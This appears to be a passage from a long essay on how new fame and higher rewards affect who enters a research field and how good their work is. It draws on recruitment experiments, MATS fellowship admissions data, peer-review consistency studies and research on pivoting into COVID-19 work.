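By contrast, an experiment in Deserranno's *Essays in Development Economics* (2015) supports the official's worry. Deserranno worked with BRAC, one of the world's largest development charities, as it recruited part-time health promoters in 315 Ugandan villages. The promoters, all women, visit households to give health advice and check on pregnant women and new mothers. They receive no salary but earn a margin on goods such as soap and salt that they sell to their neighbours.

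Because earnings varied so much, Deserranno could truthfully advertise the same job in three ways. Depending on the village, the leaflet gave the highest monthly earnings of existing promoters (up to 200,000 shillings), the average (30,000) or the lowest (at least 7,000). Women answered questions about their motives before they knew about the job, so they had no reason to exaggerate their public spirit to get it.

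The highest pay figure attracted more applicants, about three per vacancy instead of two, according to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*. It also changed who applied. Women who had never volunteered in health care were three times as likely to apply in the high-pay villages as in the low-pay ones, while women who had volunteered were 36% less likely. When Deserranno later gave the recruits a chance to donate privately to a public health charity, those from the high-pay villages gave 55% less.

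The simple entry rule can't explain why the volunteers stayed away, because more money should not put off somebody who would have come for less unless it changes what they think the job is. To check this, Deserranno showed the same leaflets to 6,844 women in other villages and asked half of them about the nature of the work. Of those who saw the lowest pay figure, 40.3% thought that promoters did the job mainly to earn money rather than to improve health. Women who saw the highest figure were 6.9 percentage points more likely to think so, and they also expected promoters to spend more of their time selling. In terms of the rule, the higher figure raised pay but lowered interest, and for some of the most public-spirited women the loss of interest outweighed the extra pay.

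This happened only with the highest figure. The average figure brought in more women who had not volunteered, but it did not significantly discourage those who had, and it did not change how people saw the job.

Over two years, recruits from the high-pay villages were 14 percentage points more likely to quit than those from the low-pay villages. They also provided fewer checks for mothers and babies. Disappointment may be part of the reason, because a woman who had read "up to 200,000" would probably earn closer to 30,000. But when Deserranno took account of how public-spirited the recruits were, the difference in quitting shrank by 40% and was no longer statistically significant, so different motives seem to explain a good part of it. BRAC now advertises the job with more emphasis on volunteering and less on earnings.

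The published version, Deserranno's *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019), reaches the same conclusions about applicants, retention and performance.

### Mexico: a higher salary

In 2011 the Mexican government recruited 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. Frederico Finan, one of the economists who studied the programme, told Government Executive (2013) that the organisers faced a dilemma. Anyone who accepts a job for a penny must love it, he said, but an offer of $100,000 also attracts people who care only about the money.

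Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, randomly assigned 106 recruitment sites to offer one of two salaries. Sixty-five sites offered 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) and the others offered 3,750. The 2,254 people who applied took a three-hour exam covering intelligence, personality and motivation.

Applicants at the high-wage sites had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the intelligence test. J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees* reports that they also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of public-service motivation. That difference is small, so it is safer to conclude that the higher salary did not make applicants less motivated by public service than that it attracted more idealistic people.

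Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that public spirit and earning power are positively correlated in the population. Their model predicts that higher wages will lower average motivation if the two are unrelated and raise it if they are correlated strongly enough, and their data fit the second case. But the applicants knew that they were taking an exam for a government job, and nobody had told them whether their answers about public service would count. Although they had signed a promise to be honest and the researchers found no sign of manipulation, their answers are weaker evidence than those from Ugandan women who did not yet know about any job.

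Also, people who telephoned about the job learned the salary from an operator only after they had registered. Hearing it then may have affected their idea of the work less than reading it on a leaflet would have.

### Why the results differ

| | Zambia | Uganda | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varied | Career or community poster | Highest, average or lowest earnings on a leaflet | Salary of 5,000 or 3,750 pesos |
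| Applicants' ability | Higher with the career poster | No difference in education | Higher with the higher salary |
| Applicants' public spirit | Lower on average, but not significantly | Lower with the highest figure | Slightly higher with the higher salary |
| Later performance | Better with the career poster | Worse with the highest figure | Not studied |

The results from Zambia and Uganda differ more in who took the jobs than in who applied. In both countries, the average applicant was less public-spirited when the rewards were more prominent, though in Zambia the difference could be due to chance. The career poster in Zambia also attracted more able people, and panels could choose them. The Ugandan applicants were all literate members of BRAC's microfinance groups and were more alike in education and earnings, so BRAC had little chance to make up for lower motivation by hiring more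 able people.

The amount of money doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. The Mexican salaries differed by a third. In Uganda the highest figure on the leaflets was almost thirty times the lowest, but women didn't fully believe it, and it raised the hourly earnings they expected by only about 30%.

Deserranno offers a better explanation. People were already familiar with the government and knew roughly what its jobs involved, so they learned little about the work from a higher salary. BRAC was new to the Ugandan villages, and the job mixed health care with selling. The women had to guess which part mattered more, and they used the pay as a clue. The explanation is plausible, but nobody can test it properly with three experiments in three countries. The Zambian job was also new, although the employer was not.

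Recruitment doesn't always matter much, either. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, by Voors, Humphreys and colleagues, describes an experiment on public services in Sierra Leone. Financial incentives and community monitoring made a difference, but recruitment had little effect.

### How far these jobs resemble research

Outsiders to a young research field, like villagers in a place where BRAC is new, don't know what the work involves or whether the people who run it are sincere. If the field suddenly offers very high salaries, people who care about the problem might take it for a commercial business and go elsewhere. A university that advertises an ordinary post in the same subject would probably not give that impression, because people already know what a university job is like.

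The two cases are less alike in the other jobs open to applicants. About 70% of the Zambian applicants were farmers, and in the population that met the entry requirements, just over half had no paid work. A civil service career was a large improvement for them. A computer scientist may have to turn down an excellent salary to join a small research institute. If ability and outside pay are closely linked in that market, the Zambian model should apply more strongly there than it did in Zambia, and the most able people who come for modest pay should care a great deal about the work.

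The quality of health work is also easier to judge than the quality of research. A supervisor can count household visits, and researchers can weigh children. Nobody can count good ideas, and a paper may take years to prove useful. The same ambition that leads health workers to visit more households might lead researchers to publish more papers that nobody needs. The Zambian results may therefore be too optimistic as a guide to science.

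None of the experiments varied fame. The closest was the Zambian experiment, in which the poster without the career message listed being "a respected leader in your community" among the benefits. The recruits it attracted put more weight on respect and status when they arrived at the training school. The experiment therefore compared a career in the health service with a mixture of service and local standing, not with pure concern for others. In Uganda, women who said that respect was the most important feature of a job were equally likely to apply whichever leaflet they saw. There is good experimental evidence for the pay and interest terms of the entry rule, but very little for the status term, which matters most for a field that has just become famous.

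### A popular theory of dilution

Many people who worry about newcomers have in mind a harsher theory, from David Chapman's essay *Geeks, MOPs, and sociopaths in subculture evolution* (2015). The essay is about music scenes and similar groups, but readers often apply it to intellectual communities. In Chapman's account, a few creators invent something new, and fanatics support them with time, money and organisation. Chapman calls both groups geeks. If the new thing is good, members of the public ("MOPs") come to enjoy it. They contribute less and prefer a milder version, which some creators start to supply. The crowd then attracts sociopaths, who copy the creators' manner and exploit the scene for money, status and sex. Eventually the scene stops being cool, the public drifts away, and the sociopaths take what is left and move on.

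Chapman's essay offers observations but no data. Its claim about who arrives has the most support. Under the entry rule, people with little interest stay out until the rewards are large, so on average they will come after the committed people who heard of the field early. In the Ugandan experiment, larger rewards attracted people with weaker public spirit, and public-spirited people stayed away. That is a worse outcome than the one Chapman describes, in which the geeks at least come first.

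There is less evidence that the crowd waters down the work. Physicists changed how they taught during the Cold War boom, but because they had far more students, not because they wanted to please an audience. A research field doesn't have an audience in the way a band does. The closest equivalent to Chapman's public may be the many authors who publish one paper on a subject and never return.

The experiments don't support the claim that people who come for rewards go on to exploit a group. Deserranno's high-pay recruits quit sooner and did less, but neither amounts to exploitation. The Zambian recruits who answered the career poster did more for their communities than the other recruits.

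The end of Chapman's account doesn't fit the earlier cases well. Authors already working on prizewinning topics tended to stay, and American physics shrank because the government cut its support, not because newcomers had exploited the field.

Ambition and concern for a problem can exist in the same person, which Chapman overlooks by sorting people into types. At the start of their training, the Zambian recruits each divided 50 beans among cards that described the benefits of the job. Both groups gave the most beans to serving the community, even the one that had answered the career poster, though some recruits may have been trying to please the interviewer. When recruits from the community districts learned during training that they could be promoted, they gave 27% more weight to career opportunities and 15% less to service.

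People with both motives cause a field no trouble as long as both lead to the same behaviour. The Zambian health ministry's policy was to choose people for further training on merit, so a recruit who wanted to become a nurse had good reason to look after the village well. The experiment can't show what the same recruit would have done if neglecting the village had been the way to get promoted.

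## Choosing from a larger pool: when more applicants means better entrants

The career poster in Zambia led to better health workers partly because local panels could choose the strongest of the people it attracted. Research programmes also choose among applicants, so a field can attract weaker applicants on average and still end up with stronger entrants. When MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, advertised more widely in 2023, it expected the average quality of its applicants to fall somewhat. Whether the quality of its fellows also falls depends on *screening*, any step that decides which would-be entrants get a place, a grant or a publication.

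### A worked example

Suppose 500 people apply to a training programme and 20% of them are suited to the work, meaning they would do good research if admitted. The programme's screening process passes 80% of the suited applicants and 10% of the others, so it admits 80 suited people and 40 unsuited ones.

Then the field becomes famous and 2,500 people apply, but only 8% are suited. Suited applicants have doubled from 100 to 200, while unsuited ones have risen from 400 to 2,300.

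| | Suited entrants | Unsuited entrants | Suited share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| After: everyone who passes gets a place | 160 | 230 | 41% |
| After: about 120 places, stricter screen | 100 | 21 | 83% |
| After: 120 places, drawn by lot from those who pass | 49 | 71 | 41% |

The stricter screen passes 50% of the suited applicants and 0.9% of the rest. It gives the programme its best intake, but it turns away 100 suited people, compared with the 20 that the old screen turned away before the surge. If the programme expands to take everyone who passes, the field gains twice as many suited people, but they are a minority and share their teachers with 230 others. The lottery is the worst outcome, because fewer suited people get in than before the surge, even though twice as many applied.

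These shares follow from the odds that an applicant is suited. The screen multiplies those odds by how many times more likely it is to pass a suited applicant than an unsuited one. Before the surge, the odds were 1 to 4 among applicants and the screen multiplied them by 8, so the odds among entrants were 2 to 1. After the surge, the odds among applicants are 2 to 23, so the screen has to multiply them by 23 to keep the odds among entrants at 2 to 1. The stricter screen multiplies them by about 56, so the odds among entrants rise.

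A programme may not be able to get that far by raising the pass mark. If the scores of suited and unsuited applicants follow two bell curves of equal width, raising the mark on the original screen until 120 people pass would admit about 91 suited people and 29 others, so 76% of entrants would be suited. That is still better than before the surge, but the original screen was very accurate. A randomly chosen suited applicant would outscore a randomly chosen unsuited one 93% of the time (a measure called the AUC, or area under the curve), compared with 50% if scores were random.

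With an AUC of 68%, suited people would get about 42 of the same 120 places before the surge and about 28 after it. The intake would get worse even though the programme had raised its pass mark and become far more selective. In this example the break-even point is an AUC of about 87%. Below that, the extra unsuited applicants who get through by luck outnumber the extra suited ones.

### How fast applications and places have grown

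Applications to MATS have grown unevenly. *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, from MATS, reports 1,184 completed applications for cohort 6.0, then 878, 1,454 and 1,296, and 2,210 for cohort 10.0, which started in summer 2026. In *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* (2025), MATS co-director Ryan Kidd put the growth at 70% a year and relayed a figure of 4.7 times a year for BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses.

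A shorter application form may explain part of the jump in 2026. MATS (2026) told applicants that most people would finish the general application in one to two hours. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025), who applied to the previous round, reported spending four hours on the general application and 22 hours on the whole process. A long form puts off people who are only mildly interested, so shortening it probably brings in more of them.

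The surge is also smaller when counted in people rather than applications. About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before, and yeedrag applied to seven programmes within a few months. Adding up applications across fellowships would count such people many times.

As far as the records show, applicants' formal qualifications have not declined. The share with doctorates rose from 20% in cohort 6.0 to 28% in cohort 9.0. It then apparently fell to 8% in cohort 10.0, but the education categories for that cohort add up to only 75%, so missing records may explain the fall.

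The number of places has grown too. MATS (2026) is moving to three cohorts a year. SPAR (2025), a remote, part-time programme that pairs beginners with experienced mentors, offered more than 80 projects in autumn 2025, nearly double the round before, and over 130 the following spring. SPAR doesn't pay or house its participants, so it can expand whenever more mentors volunteer. According to yeedrag, SPAR accepted about 18% of applicants and MATS about 8% in those rounds, while ERA, another fellowship, accepted perhaps 1%, though these figures are partly hearsay.

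Mentors are harder to find than applicants. After 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS concluded that a shortage of senior mentors was keeping promising candidates out. Jobs are also growing more slowly than applications. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the number of full-time technical posts grows by 21% a year. If posts kept growing at that rate and MATS applications at Kidd's 70%, the number of MATS applicants for each post would rise by about 40% a year. So places in AI safety are not fixed, but they are scarce enough that it matters a great deal how well programs and employers screen applicants.

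### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

MATS (2026) has published 31 analyses of its own admissions, which is unusually open for a training programme. Before Cohort 10.0, *streams* (groups of one or more mentors with a shared research agenda) did most of the reviewing. Cohort 10.0 was the first with a fully centralised review.

In the first stage, applicants described their background and motivation, and a language model removed those who clearly fell below a minimum standard. In the second, a language model graded the remaining applications against written criteria. For empirical research, by far the largest track, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Applicants who passed could apply to particular streams, and the mentors ranked the people they wanted.

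| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first stage | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 36% |
| Got a work test, interview or ranking | 519 | 24% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

These figures, from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, mean that almost 1,400 people dropped out before any stream reviewed them.

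In the whole empirical pool, the composite score had an AUC of 0.82 for predicting whom mentors would rank. This overstates how well the score predicts mentors' choices, because most people with low scores never reached the mentors and so could not be ranked. Among applicants who did reach the streams, MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.68, the same as the weak screen in the worked example. The comparison is rough, because MATS measured agreement with mentors' choices rather than suitability, and only among people who had already passed two stages. But the result gives no reason to think that the score alone would be enough to screen a much larger and weaker pool.

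The score distinguished only slightly between good and very good applicants. Among those who reached the streams, mentors ranked 28%, 35% and 38% of the people in the top three tenths by score, according to MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*. MATS recommends rejecting everyone below roughly the 30th to 40th percentile in future, saying that mentors almost never rank such people, but its own table shows that mentors ranked 19% of the lowest tenth and 30% of the third-lowest. A cutoff at the 30th percentile would have excluded 32 of the 130 ranked applicants in the table.

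Some people with low scores had reached the streams by other routes. Neel Nanda, a mentor who studies the inner workings of AI models, runs a separate selection process. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 14 of the trainees Nanda had chosen had composite scores too low to advance, yet streams ranked eight of them. Nanda's own stream may account for several of the eight, so the result mainly shows that two serious selection processes can pick different people.

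They may also have been looking for different things. MATS found that mentors who study the internal workings of models put more weight on mathematics, while those who work on controlling untrustworthy models cared more about software engineering and soft skills. The worked example treats suitability as one quality, but different kinds of work call for different qualities, so a single score for the whole field is a compromise.

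Mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* attributes most of this gap to the earlier stages, but it was still large among empirical applicants who reached the streams, at 26% for returning applicants and 15% for first-timers. Returning applicants may have learned more about the subject or about the application form. The weaker rejected applicants may also have given up, so that only the stronger ones reapplied.

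MATS also tried to assess whether applicants wanted to join for the right reasons. It asked them to put a list of AI risks in order and scored them on how closely they matched a reference order. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of the applicants who scored in the top fifth on this question and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. But the score measures only agreement with the reference order, which a well-prepared applicant can learn without caring about the risks. The number of kinds of AI safety activity applicants had taken part in barely predicted whether mentors ranked them.

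### Whether the screen finds good researchers

Mentors' choices are only guesses about who will do good work. For earlier cohorts, MATS can compare applications with the ratings mentors gave fellows during the programme.

In cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0, applicants with higher scores on a timed coding test were clearly more likely to get in (AUCs between 0.70 and 0.78). Among those who got in, scores had little relation to mentors' ratings (correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02). MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* concludes that the test does not predict performance and argues against using it to score applicants.

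That conclusion goes too far. Nobody rated the applicants MATS rejected, who included most of those with poor coding scores, so we don't know how they would have done. Height probably doesn't predict much about who plays best within a professional basketball team, but that doesn't mean the team could ignore height when recruiting. Selection can also lower the correlation, since someone admitted with a low coding score probably had another strength that made up for it.

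Other parts of the application did not predict ratings well either. All the available information together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. Each analysis used between 55 and 67 fellows, and a model fitted to so few people usually predicts less accurately for new people. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* says that a programme can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and calls fine ranking within the top fifth "largely guesswork".

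The mentors' ratings may themselves be partly guesswork, which would limit how accurately any admissions process could predict them. Mentors scored fellows on four qualities, including research execution and knowledge of AI safety, but MATS found that the four scores mostly rose and fell together, as if each mentor had formed one general impression of each fellow.

It is too early to say whether the larger pool has produced better fellows. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that mentors' average ratings for cohorts 6.0 to 9.0 were 7.2, 7.3, 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, but the pool for cohort 9.0 was only 9% larger than the one for cohort 6.0. The big increase came with cohort 10.0, which had no ratings when MATS did the analysis in May 2026.

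### What overload does to screening

The worked example assumed that the screen stays equally accurate when applications multiply by five. But if a programme has 250 hours for reading, 500 applications get half an hour each, while 2,500 get six minutes. Reviewers that short of time look for things they can check quickly, such as a famous university, a list of publications or a referee whose name they recognise.

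American hospitals have had to choose among large numbers of applicants for longer than AI safety programmes have. *Use Case 2*, from the AAMC, which represents American medical schools, describes training programmes that receive thousands of applications and can interview only a fraction. It calls manual screening slow and inconsistent between reviewers, though it also recommends a software tool as the solution. Exam scores are an obvious shortcut, but they stop distinguishing between applicants once everybody does well. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Charting Outcomes in the Match* (2026), by a commentator on medical training, notes that scores on the main licensing exam have risen and bunched together, which makes it harder for hospitals to tell applicants apart.

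Some shortcuts for judging applicants are useful. MATS found that reviewers' scores for publication record were the most consistent signal across cohorts. But a publication record depends on past opportunities as well as ability, and selecting on it favours people who already work in research over capable people who have just heard of the field.

Referrals have a similar bias. In MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those without one. An insider's opinion is useful, as it was in Crane's invisible colleges, but a programme that relies heavily on referrals will miss people who learned about the field from the news, and so lose some of the benefit of public attention.

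The evidence that these referees pick better researchers is weak. In cohort 9.0, mentors gave an average rating of 7.65 to the 32 fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.31 to the other 54. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that having such a referee did not help predict the ratings after accounting for the reviewers' own scores. Fellows with a referee from academic AI research received lower ratings than the rest, 7.18 against 7.67, although applicants with such referees were more likely to be ranked in the following cohort. As with the coding test, only admitted applicants have ratings.

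AI has made written applications less informative too. A thoughtful essay used to show that the applicant had at least spent some time on it. Now a person with no particular interest in the field can produce a fluent essay in minutes. Suppose this doubles the share of unsuited applicants who pass the original screen, from 10% to 20%. If everyone who passes gets a place, the suited share of entrants after the surge falls from 41% to 26%.

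MATS forbids applicants to use language models except where a form or test allows it, although it used such models itself to grade the applications. A detection program flagged at least one answer as AI-written for 772 (37%) of the 2,104 people it could check. Mentors ranked 5.1% of the applicants whose explanation of their views on AI risk looked AI-written and 9.7% of those whose explanation looked human. MATS's *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* doesn't establish whether reviewers deliberately penalized apparent AI use or just found these applications weaker. Detectors also make mistakes, particularly with people who use AI to correct their English, and they may miss carefully rewritten text.

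A short piece of real work should be harder to fake than an essay. At the final stage, 393 applicants took a test of research judgement in which they evaluated an imaginary research project. Their scores predicted mentors' rankings about as well as the composite did. Mentors ranked 47% of the people in the test's top group and 12% of those in the bottom group. The scores also had almost no correlation with the composite, so the test provided new information about applicants, which a programme with too many of them needs more than a higher pass mark.

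But MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* also reports that 24 people misused AI on the test. They averaged 64.2, almost the same as the 55 people in the top group, who averaged 64.4. If nobody had caught them, they could have made up about 30% of the apparent top group.

Adding more measures does not always help. MATS's *D1 — Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* counted how many of five measures each applicant scored above the median on. The measures included the composite, the coding test and the test of research judgement. The count predicted which applicants mentors ranked with an AUC of 0.68, the same as the composite alone. Mentors ranked 16 of the 24 people who were above the median on all five, so the method may help find a few outstanding applicants. Applicants who had not taken a test counted as below the median on it,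 which probably made the count less accurate.

### How well reviewers agree about research

Screening continues after people enter a field, when reviewers decide which papers to publish. Reviewers might be expected to agree more, because they judge finished research and not just plans for it.

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, sent 166 submitted papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. Two committees that accepted the same number of papers at random would have disagreed on 39%, so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by much. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

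Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the experiment, followed up on the papers seven years later in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Higher reviewer scores did not go with more citations among the accepted papers, but they did among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but the result resembles what MATS found about its applicants.

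The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, when it received more than five times as many papers. Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, reported that the committees disagreed on 23% of papers, and that about half of the accepted papers would change if the process were run again. Growth had not made the decisions noticeably less consistent. However, the conference still accepted about a quarter of its submissions, and their analysis suggested that a lower acceptance rate would make the decisions more arbitrary. A fellowship has to lower its acceptance rate if its applications grow faster than its places.

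The language model that advised MATS on which streams an applicant might suit was also better at rejecting applicants than at choosing them. According to MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, mentors almost never ranked the people it advised them to reject, but they ranked only about 3% of those it recommended. A screen like this can save mentors from reading applications with almost no chance, but they still have to make the difficult choices among the rest.

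Applicants can get past an unreliable screen by applying to several programmes. If seven programmes each pass 10% of unsuited applicants, and make their mistakes independently, an unsuited person who applies to all seven has a 52% chance of getting into at least one. The true figure should be lower, because real programmes look at similar evidence and probably make many of the same mistakes. Still, their decisions differ a good deal. yeedrag received offers from ERA and from Astra, a paid fellowship in Berkeley, but not from MATS or MARS, a mostly online programme. SPAR rejected yeedrag, then reversed the decision after two mentors asked what had happened.

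### The people who are turned away

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* separates "near misses", who would have been a good fit if there had been room, from applicants who need more training, applied to the wrong kind of programme or are unlikely ever to suit the work. Many programmes send all of them the same letter. In the worked example, the stricter screen rejects 100 suitable people, and some of them will leave the field if they can't tell how close they came. Telling them would take little effort, but programmes often can't identify them from the results of a noisy screen.

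Programmes could test their selection and training by comparing the later careers of applicants just below the cut-off with those of applicants just above it. If the rejected group did equally good research elsewhere, the selection process would not be separating good applicants from very good ones, or the training would not be adding much. Assigning a few places by lottery among applicants near the cut-off would make the comparison fairer. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* looked at 17 programmes and found that none had published a follow-up of rejected applicants or any other comparison group.

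## How good the newcomers' research is: COVID-19, crowded races and useful outsiders

Admissions records can't show whether a field produces better or worse research after it becomes famous, but studies of other sciences offer more direct evidence. Some compare papers by people who moved into a subject with papers by people who stayed where they were, and others compare papers on a fashionable subject with papers on ordinary ones.

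These studies mostly measure quality by counting citations or by using checklists of research methods. Citations are easy to count for millions of papers, but they depend on how many people notice a paper as well as on how good it is. Checklists measure quality more directly, because they cover details like whether a medical team followed its patients for long enough, but somebody has to read every paper to fill them in. The two measures gave different results for COVID-19 research.

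### The pivot penalty

Ryan Hill and colleagues studied millions of papers and patents to find out whether researchers' work does worse the further they move from what they did before. Their article, *The pivot penalty in research*, appeared in *Nature* in 2025. To measure how far a paper lies from its author's earlier work, they compared the journals it cites with the journals the author had cited before. Each set of references becomes a list of counts, one for each journal, and the distance between the two lists a and b is

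distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

A distance of 0 means the author cites the same mix of journals as before, and a distance of 1 means the two lists have no journal in common. Suppose an author's earlier papers contain 30 references to journal A and 40 to journal B, while the new paper contains 30 references to B and 40 to journal C. Then a · b = 40 × 30 = 1,200, and each list has length 50, so the distance is 1 − 1,200/2,500 = 0.52.

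Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was among the most-cited 5% in its field and year. About 7% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were hits, compared with about 2% of the most distant ones. They call this decline the *pivot penalty*. They found it in nearly every field, and it has grown over the past five decades.

People who change direction may differ from those who don't. For example, a scientist whose work is going badly has more reason to change subject, and might have written weak papers anyway. Hill and colleagues therefore also studied researchers who moved because of outside events, such as the retraction of work they had been building on, and still found the penalty.

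The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a public review of the research, raises the possibility of other explanations, such as the timing of rewards. A paper that brings an idea into a new field might take longer to find readers. The review also objects that the analysis explores the benefits of pivoting too little, and it questions the use of journals instead of fields to measure how far researchers move. An astronomer who takes up ecology but keeps citing *Nature* and *Science* would seem to have moved less far than they had.

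### A popular subject and a long move

COVID-19 drew many researchers far from their usual work. Hill and colleagues examined about 83,000 papers on it and found that writing about COVID-19 raised a paper's citations, but distance from the author's earlier work lowered them.

Both can be true because they come from different comparisons. The first row of the table below is roughly what Hill and colleagues found for papers in general, and the second row is invented.

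| Chance of a hit | Close to the author's earlier work | Far from it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subject | 7% | 2% |
| Famous subject | 28% | 8% |

A rush into a famous subject can make sense for each researcher who joins it and still lower the average quality of the work. A researcher who leaves familiar work on an ordinary subject for unfamiliar work on the famous one raises their chance of a hit from 7% to 8%. Specialists who were already there have a 28% chance, so if newcomers come to write half of the papers, the average for the subject falls from 28% to 18%.

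The extra citations probably reflect the subject more than the quality of the papers. Whitaker, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025), in *How COVID-19 affected academic publishing*, analysed 17 million papers and found that COVID-19 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 had received 16 citations each on average, against four for other articles from those years. Citations also correlated more strongly with news and social media coverage for COVID-19 articles (a rank correlation of 0.58) than for other articles (0.33). Part of that difference may be an artefact, since most other articles get no media coverage and so can't be ranked by it. Journalists may also sometimes pick out the better papers, in which case the correlation would partly reflect quality.

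Ioannidis, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues (2021), in *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature*, ranked authors by the citation impact of their work on the disease. Thirty of the top 300 were journalists or editors who had written news stories and editorials for major journals. Those pieces may have been useful, but writing them doesn't make someone a leading researcher on the virus.

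The pivot penalty among COVID-19 papers is harder to dismiss in this way, because all of the papers shared the fame of the subject.

### Why distance lowers impact

Hill and colleagues considered reputation, audience and lack of expertise as explanations for the newcomers' fewer citations. Only lack of expertise would mean that the newcomers' research was worse.

The first possible cause of the penalty is the loss of reputation. Epidemiologists are unlikely to know a chemist who is well known among chemists, and may ignore that chemist's paper on epidemics when they would have read it if they knew the name. If this were the main cause, the penalty should be small for people who have not yet made a name anywhere. But Hill and colleagues found it at every career stage, and *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports one even in admissions to doctoral programmes, where applicants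 who wanted to change discipline were less likely to get a place.

Prejudice among admissions committees could explain that. But a prejudiced committee would admit only the very best of the people changing discipline, who should then do better than their classmates. Those admitted were instead less likely to graduate and no more likely to write exceptionally successful papers. This suggests that the committees were not simply missing good people, though the test isn't conclusive, because these students may have had less help from their departments.

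A shortage of readers is another plausible explanation, since an author's old audience may not follow them into a new subject and the new audience may not know where to find their work. But projects further from a researcher's earlier work were also published less often, and more distant patents had less impact in the market. Neither measure depends on citations from other scholars, though editors do consider who is likely to read a paper.

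Some direct evidence suggests that lack of expertise contributes to the penalty. Hill and colleagues found that researchers who had moved a long way made little use of established combinations of earlier knowledge, as one would expect of people who don't know the literature well. People who knew the literature but chose to ignore it might do the same, but then more of their papers should have been hits. Inexperience therefore probably accounts for a good part of the penalty, although nobody has measured how much.

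### Who wrote the COVID-19 papers

By 1 August 2021, 720,801 people had published on COVID-19, according to Ioannidis and colleagues, more than 7% of everyone who had published in any science since the start of 2020. No earlier epidemic had drawn nearly as many authors. Among people with at least five full papers, 245,222 published on COVID-19 for the first time in 2020, compared with a high of 17,968 for HIV/AIDS in any year.

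At least one researcher from each of the 174 scientific subfields in the classification wrote about COVID-19. Participation was highest in the most relevant fields, with 37% of researchers in emergency and critical care medicine and 32% of virologists. Only 1.7% of physicists and astronomers took part, but that was 5,364 people. Specialists in fisheries, ornithology and architecture also contributed, as did an expert on solar cells who wrote about the spread of the disease among health workers.

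Most authors stayed fairly close to their usual subjects. For 28% of them, the COVID-19 work fell mainly outside the three subfields in which they had published most. Some of these authors were still qualified to write what they did. A specialist in music, for example, may be the right person to write about how the pandemic affected musicians. Ioannidis and colleagues were worried about a smaller group who tried to answer medical questions without medical training, though they could not estimate its size. They call this "epistemic trespassing", and suspect that people who work with data of any kind are especially prone to it. A flawed paper of this sort may also pass peer review, because the same people become reviewers.

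About 19% of the most influential active scientists (the top 2% of their subfields by citations) had published on COVID-19, twice the rate among established authors generally. A famous subject can evidently attract very able people, as the prizewinning topics did, but they may still be beginners in it.

Ioannidis, Collins and colleagues report in *Massive covidization and subsequent decovidization of the scientific literature* that 2 million authors had produced 718,660 publications on COVID-19 by August 2024.

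### Whether the methods were worse

These counts of authors don't measure the quality of the papers. In *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research*, Jung, Di Santo and colleagues (2021) had pairs of reviewers score the methods of clinical papers published by mid-May 2020. They matched 539 of the papers with an article of the same type from the same journal, usually from about a year earlier.

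| Type of study | COVID-19 papers | Earlier papers |
|---|---|---|
| Case series, which describe a group of patients (score out of 5) | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Cohort studies, which follow groups over time (out of 8) | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Case–control studies, which compare people with and without a disease (out of 8) | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Studies of diagnostic tests (share with a low risk of bias) | 23% | 45% |

Journals had accepted the COVID-19 papers after a median of 13 days, compared with 110 days for the earlier ones.

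Some of the gap was unavoidable. One item on the checklists was whether the researchers followed their patients for long enough, and 57% of the COVID-19 case series met that standard, against 97% of the earlier ones. Nobody could have followed a patient for a year when the disease was five months old. This item accounts for about 40% of the difference between the two groups for case series and about 30% for cohort studies. The rest is harder to excuse. COVID-19 researchers were also less likely to have selected a representative group of patients. Excluding case series, they calculated in advance how many patients they needed in only 1.5% of their studies, compared with 11.5% of the earlier ones.

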